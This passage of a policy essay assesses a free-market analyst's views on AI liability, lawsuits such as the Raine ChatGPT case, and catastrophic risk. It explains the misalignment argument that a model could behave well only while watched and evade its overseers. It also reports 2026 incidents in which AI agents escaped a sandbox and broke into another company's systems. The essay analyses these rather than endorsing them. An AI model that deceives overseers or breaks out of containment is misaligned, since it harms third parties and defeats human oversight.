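Her main objection was that much of the research on social media and mental health records a single moment, so it can't show whether the scrolling or the distress came first. Her legal objection concerned Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. K.G.M.'s lawyers tried to avoid it by suing over product design, such as endless scrolling, rather than content. Melugin replied that Section 230 bars the suit if the content caused the harm, and that the First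 Amendment protects a platform's choices about how to present content in any case. She warned that a win for the plaintiff would "open the floodgates" to suits against rich companies whether or not they had caused any harm.

After nine days of deliberation, the jurors found that Meta and Google were both negligent and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff, Fortune (2026) reported. They awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 percent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Before the verdict, Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Trial Sparks Reckoning for Product Design* (2026) noted that a product-liability ruling against the platforms could also raise the legal risk for AI products.

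Melugin's demand for proof that a product caused harm fits her general position, since someone who wants evidence of harm before a regulation should also want it before a verdict. Her First Amendment argument fits much less well. If the Constitution protects a product's design as speech, a plaintiff may lose however strong the proof of harm, and the lawsuit that was supposed to make prior rules unnecessary is no longer available. She can hold both views only if she accepts that some real injuries will have no remedy.

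### The death of a sixteen-year-old

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court that August, alleging that the chatbot had helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in them. Senator Josh Hawley used the story to argue for binding federal rules, and Melugin responded to him on Chicago's Morning Answer. She called the tragedy real and the wish to regulate understandable, but thought effective rules would be far harder to write than Hawley acknowledged.

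No new statute was needed to bring the case. The parents' complaint relies on negligence, product liability, California's unfair competition law and the state's rules on wrongful death, and each requires something different:

- **Negligence:** OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and that failure was a substantial factor in the death.
- **Defective design:** ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or its design carried risks that outweighed its benefits. On the second of these tests, once the plaintiffs show that the design caused the harm, California law makes the company prove that the benefits were greater.
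- **Failure to warn:** OpenAI knew or could have known of a danger that ordinary users would not recognize, and gave no adequate warning.
- **Unfair competition:** OpenAI engaged in an unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice that cost the plaintiffs money or property. A court can order the company to change its conduct or return money, but can't award damages under this law.

Product liability claims also depend on whether a chatbot counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims to proceed against the companion service Character.AI in a suit over a boy's death. Section 230 is probably a weaker defense for ChatGPT than it was for Instagram, because ChatGPT writes its own replies rather than hosting other people's content.

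Causation is likely to be the hardest part. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with some exceptions. In November 2025 OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. It said he had shown signs of risk long before he used the product, had got around its safeguards, and had received more than 100 suggestions to seek help. The case had not gone to trial by the end of that year. Other families have since sued. They include a mother whose case appears in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* and three sets of plaintiffs represented by Tech Justice Law (2026), one of which sued over the death of a fifteen-year-old.

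In the interview, Melugin objected mainly to age verification. To keep children out, a service has to check adults too, so nearly every American who wanted to use a chatbot would have to hand over identifying information. The resulting database would attract thieves, and she thinks the requirement probably violates the First Amendment. The privacy objection is strong. The constitutional objection is less certain than it was, because in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages. However, a chatbot that helps with homework is a very different case.

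Neither objection applies to a rule requiring chatbots to end conversations about methods of suicide and refer users to help. The rule would also protect adults, and nobody would have to show identification.

She would rather rely on parents, who know their own child and can use the controls already on phones and other devices. That was not much of a safeguard in Raine's case, because OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT only in September 2025, five months after he died and one month after his parents sued. The timing lends some support to her broader view, since OpenAI added the controls under pressure from a lawsuit and bad publicity, with no federal rule requiring them.

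### Enforcement in late 2026

Lawsuits filed in late 2026 support her claim that existing law applies to AI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October in separate but coordinated cases, and that many of the claims resemble earlier ones against Meta. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026) that California also sued the company on 16 November, alleging that a July break-in at another company by OpenAI's agents was foreseeable because safeguards were inadequate.

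The FTC has been using its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive practices. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

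None of this is light-touch for companies, and preempting state AI statutes would not stop it if states keep their consumer protection laws, as Melugin says they should. A developer could then face attorneys general in fifty states, each enforcing a different general statute, and would learn what each statute required only from court judgments. In October a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion under the state's Unfair Practices Act over public statements about its content moderation and data practices. CEI's *New Mexico's infinite money glitch* (2026), which is not credited to Melugin, treats the penalty as an attack on free speech. A published rule setting out what developers must do could well cost them less than liability under these general statutes.

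### Where lawsuits fall short

The economist Steven Shavell set out the classic comparison of liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when companies know more than officials about their own risks, as they usually do in AI, and it costs little when nothing goes wrong. It works badly when victims can't sue successfully or the company can't pay.

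People harmed by AI may not know whom to sue, and even when they do, as in the Raine case, the company can point to other causes.

A company has less incentive to prevent damage it couldn't fully pay for. Suppose a hypothetical company has $10 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It would turn down a $300 million precaution that removed the risk, even though the benefit to society would be more than three times what the precaution cost.

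Courts are also slow, as the 13-year IBM case in Melugin's own testimony shows. If that case lasted too long for anyone to learn much from it about the computer market, a suit over an AI model may end long after the company has retired the model.

Defenders of liability reply that companies change their products without waiting for a verdict. TikTok and Snap settled with K.G.M. before her trial began. Class actions let people with small losses sue together, and punitive damages can make up for the cases that victims never bring. Regulators are slow too, and they have to guess at harms that a court can examine in detail. Carroll (2026), in *The Hammurabi solution to AI*, would go further and hold companies strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Melugin, who fears a flood of lawsuits even under the present rules, has shown no sign of supporting strict liability.

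The reply is convincing for harms that are fairly common, that victims can trace to a product and that a company can afford to pay for. Under strict liability, victims must still prove that the product caused the harm, and they can't collect damages from a company that has run out of money. Such a company couldn't pay a fine either. Compulsory insurance could cover part of the gap and safety duties before release could cover more, but Melugin has not proposed compulsory insurance and wants proof of harm before imposing safety duties.

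## How does she answer arguments about catastrophic risk and misalignment?

Melugin has said little about catastrophic risk, the risk of very large-scale and possibly irreversible harm, up to human extinction. Her few remarks suggest she thinks the danger isn't close, that people will know more about safeguards when it is, and that AI companies already have good reasons to be careful.

### Her statements from 2023 to 2026

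In an August 2023 Fox News op-ed, Melugin wrote that "doomsday predictions are no substitute for proof of actual problems." The op-ed followed an open letter in March that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments, and a statement in May, signed by hundreds of prominent people, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Melugin listed fears ranging from job losses to "an existential threat to humanity itself" and said people had lived with all of them in other contexts. She didn't think existential threats called for immediate concern yet, and assumed that "we'll have learned more about safeguards" by the time they did.

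Nuclear war is the closest thing to an existential threat that people have lived with, and no government lets companies build nuclear weapons without permission. Melugin's remark about safeguards matters more because it is a forecast. She predicted, without offering evidence, that knowledge of safeguards would grow at least as fast as the danger.

That November she wrote in *National Review* that nobody can realize AI's potential and "simultaneously eliminate all hazard". This is true, but it doesn't settle how much hazard to accept when the worst outcome is permanent.

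In its 2025 agenda, CEI dismissed the "AI apocalypse" as highly speculative and advised Congress to focus on immediate problems such as data security and election interference. It also called it important "to monitor long-term risks", but didn't specify who should monitor them or what finding would justify action. It wanted the national security agencies to handle threats from bad actors, which leaves out cases where the AI system itself is the problem. Later that year, according to Chicago's Morning Answer, Melugin compared worries about AI to earlier ones about misinformation and bias online, and expected society to adapt as it had before.

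Melugin's fullest remarks on safety date from June 2026 and are available only in a paraphrase by Chicago's Morning Answer. Anthropic had just released a model with safeguards that pass requests about biological weapons or software exploits to an older model. The company had first given about 200 organizations access so that they could find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had the same tool. According to that paraphrase, Melugin saw this as how companies behave when they have both a moral duty and customers to keep. She added that there is no realistic future in which AI billionaires enjoy their yachts in the Mediterranean while civilization collapses.

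In the same month, Melugin said in a statement for the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) that Congress should "deliberate very carefully" on how to balance safety with innovation and competitiveness. In their op-ed, Nighohossian and Melugin urged lawmakers not to "act out of fear" but didn't discuss catastrophe. Her CEI staff page lists nothing on the subject after that.

### The case for misalignment

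None of these statements addresses the technical argument about misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of aims or methods that its developers and users did not intend. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) lists "the loss of alignment or control over increasingly powerful systems" among the serious risks ahead. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann explain how it could happen in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). Developers shape a model's aims indirectly, by rewarding outputs that score well, and a model can score well while pursuing something other than what they wanted, such as pleasing whoever does the scoring. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference. A capable model with the wrong aim would therefore have a reason to evade its overseers, and to behave well for as long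 as they could correct it. If so, good test results are weak evidence of safety, and they get weaker as models become better at recognizing tests.

This is an argument about what could happen, and each step is open to dispute. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) examines the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligent AI. Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist who shares much of Melugin's outlook, answered the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Reason. Melugin could have made any of these replies. She also needs one to defend her demand for proof, because that proof would stay hidden if a model behaved well only under observation.

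### Broughel: Kyoto and Pascal's mugging

Two of her CEI colleagues have explored the subject further, though their arguments aren't necessarily hers. In his October 2023 paper *Rules for Robots*, James Broughel adapts a method that CEI's founder, Fred Smith, used in 1997 to assess the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on greenhouse gases. Under this method, policymakers first ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks, is scientifically possible. They then ask whether the risk is existential, moderate or benign, and whether a remedy is feasible and at what cost. The answers help them choose between prevention, which relies on regulation, and resilience, which relies on markets and on having the wealth to cope with whatever happens.

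Broughel combines the answers into eight scenarios. Resilience is better in four of them, and either resilience or prevention could be better in the other four. He concludes that resilience should be the default. But counting scenarios can't establish a default, because some are more likely than others and some have much higher stakes. Resilience is better when AGI is impossible, when it is harmless, and in two cases where no remedy would work. None of those cases applies to a lawmaker who faces a serious danger and has a workable remedy. Broughel thinks either approach could be better even then, because a ban might stop careful firms while rogue states and criminals carried on.

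He is also wrong to report that the United States roughly met its Kyoto target despite staying out of the agreement. The target was 7 percent below the 1990 level, averaged over 2008 to 2012, and American emissions in 2012 were still above the 1990 level. The parallel also weakens the case for waiting, since, as he acknowledges, scientists now tend to agree that the planet is warming.

Broughel's other main argument concerns "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks for his victim's wallet today and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. If the reward is large enough, multiplying it by even a minuscule chance that the mugger is honest gives more than the wallet is worth. Broughel thinks people use the threat of extinction in the same way, to justify any sacrifice however remote the danger. In response, he demands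 evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed remedy would work.

That is a good defense against invented dangers, but it is much less help with a danger that might have a several percent chance of happening, since people routinely insure against less likely events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. This undermines confident predictions of doom and, equally, any claim that the probability is too small to bother with.

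Broughel concedes more than Melugin. He accepts that strict oversight can make sense for harm that is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of restricting software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. He generally prefers to wait and see, but admits that this "may not work for existential risks, although presumably there will be early signs". He relies on that assumption as much as Melugin relies on the one she introduces with "assumedly".

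### Crews: misalignment by design

In *Welcome to the Machine*, Clyde Wayne Crews (2026) sees the danger in government. Responding to OpenAI's proposals, he argues that subsidies, public-private partnerships and federal standards would tie AI companies to the state, resulting in "misalignment by design". To OpenAI's claim that market forces alone aren't sufficient, he replies that the federal government has already displaced them through funding, contracts and protection from liability. He also cites *The Economist*'s observation that alarm about AI can be profitable for the dominant firms.

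He would stop federal agencies from subsidizing or steering AI, limit how far the government can shield its contractors from liability, and ban AI in warrantless surveillance. He would rely on private insurance, contracts and competition to contain the remaining risk. In *Misalignment by design*, a later post for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, he adds that the debate over regulating companies ignores the government's military use of AI.

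Governments could do great harm with AI, and a company that has to pay for its own accidents will take more care. But Crews has changed the meaning of "misalignment". In the technical sense, a system is misaligned when it fails to do what its makers intended, and this can happen in a private laboratory with no federal contracts. He gives no reason to think such a failure is unlikely. If it is likely, an army that relies on AI is one of the worst places for it, so his worry about militarization adds to the worry about technical misalignment.

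### When an error can't be undone

Melugin's approach depends on learning from mistakes, so it matters whether anyone can repair them. In an invented example, a company can release a new system now or spend a year studying it first. The delay would cost the public $50 billion in lost benefits. There is a 10 percent chance that the system has a serious fault, which would do $100 billion of damage a year. The study would catch half of such faults.

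| | Fault the company can fix after a year | Fault nobody can fix for 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total damage if the fault occurs | $100 billion | $5,000 billion |
| Expected damage avoided by waiting | 0.10 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $5 billion | 0.10 × 0.5 × $5,000 billion = $250 billion |
| Cost of waiting | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Better choice | Release now | Wait |
| Chance of a fault at which waiting breaks even | 100 percent | 2 percent |

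The first year is equally bad in both cases. If the fault is fixable, Melugin is right by a wide margin, and waiting is worthwhile only if the fault is certain. If the fault is lasting, a 2 percent chance of it is enough to justify the delay. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued more generally in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when one of the options is permanent and more information is expected.

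The example also shows when her argument about knowledge is strong. If the study caught only 1 fault in 100, waiting would avoid only $5 billion of expected damage even if the damage were lasting, and release would be better. With these numbers, the study must catch at least a tenth of the faults to be worth the delay. Someone who believes, as she does, that only real use reveals what goes wrong will expect it to catch few. Her position is weaker for permanent faults, because real use reveals them too late to prevent the damage.

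*Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026) says that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". That claim is hard to deny, and it defeats Melugin's argument that a richer society copes better with whatever goes wrong. The paper also calls for an international ban on developing more powerful systems, which needs further support because it depends on how likely extinction is and whether a ban would hold.

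Her side's best reply is that delay also does permanent harm, because people can die waiting for a treatment. Broughel's example is golden rice, engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, which European regulation may have delayed by up to ten years. ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) makes a similar case against a bill to ban superintelligence, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs. A remedy could also be worse than the danger. Broughel warns that a global surveillance state set up to control AI might itself become a permanent tyranny.

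These objections are strong against an open-ended ban but much weaker against a few months of testing, because people can notice when a delay has gone on too long and end it.

### Careful companies in a race

Melugin's remark about yachts is true but incomplete. No executive would profit from the collapse of civilization, and Anthropic's staged release shows that a company can take expensive precautions even when no law requires them.

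But executives choose between releasing a product and letting a rival release one first. Suppose five laboratories are equally close to a dangerous system and one stops. It gives up its place in the market while the other four keep working. Each may prefer that all five slow down, but none gains by slowing down alone. Murray (2023) reported that the signatories of the 2023 pause letter described AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race".

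Fear for their own safety doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from working on technology they believe could cause a catastrophe, either. According to Newport, several Anthropic employees have said online that they think the kinds of AI they are building could kill billions of people within a few years. They may be wrong about the danger, and some may believe that the world is safer with them at the frontier than with someone less careful.

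A company has even less incentive to prevent a smaller disaster, because most of the victims would be people outside the company. Its owners can lose only what the company is worth. An executive who accepts a 1 percent risk of disaster in return for a large fortune also imposes that risk on everyone else.

Defenders of the market can reply that governments race too, and that an official who makes a bad decision about AI rarely faces consequences. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025) made a constructive suggestion in comments to the White House, asking for new antitrust guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including on AI safety and security. The antitrust agencies withdrew the old guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. A 2014 policy statement still reassures companies that share information about cyberattacks, but it deals with traditional threats.

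Clearer guidance would let laboratories agree on some precautions without fearing an antitrust case. That would address the race directly without creating a new regulator. But laboratories wouldn't have to cooperate. One that stays out of an agreement gets ahead while the others slow down, so the least careful company has the strongest reason to refuse.

### Whether a warning comes in time

Nighohossian and Melugin wrote that capabilities double every four months. At that rate, capabilities would grow 64-fold in two years, which is not long for Congress to pass a law and an agency to enforce it. If a model could do an hour's work at the time of a warning, its successors could do eight working days' work by the time a rule took effect two years later. A 64-fold increase in the length of tasks doesn't mean 64 times the danger, but it leaves little time to act once there is proof. Sam Altman,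 OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that models are developing faster than people can anticipate.

The best free-market answer is that the speed of AI progress makes regulating difficult too, since a rule written for this year's models may be useless for next year's. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute offers an alternative in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements with most frontier companies to test their models before launch, and Londoño thinks it can serve as an "early alert system".

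That would help if officials know how to respond to a warning. In July, Londoño (2026) objected in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* to a weeks-long shutdown that the government had imposed on safety grounds through what he calls "questionable export controls". He treats the shutdown as a government error, and it may have been. It also suggests that a government without settled rules will improvise when it is frightened, which is hardly better for companies than a published rule.

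### The containment failures of 2026

According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks of one another that summer. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is the kind of "proof of actual problems" that Melugin asked for in 2023. It also harmed a third party, which is a standard example of market failure.

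The break-in was far from a catastrophe, though. Leaving the sandbox counts as misalignment because the agents' developers had not intended them to use that method. It doesn't show that the agents had a lasting aim of their own or wanted to harm people, and nobody can calculate a probability of extinction from it.

The summer's incidents give some support to Broughel's guess that early signs would precede a disaster, since they came before any disaster and the organizations involved made them public. But early signs protect people only if someone responds to them. One narrow response would be to require developers to verify that their sandboxes are secure and to report any escape. The rule would still have to pass Melugin's cost test, but she could no longer reject it for lack of a demonstrated problem.
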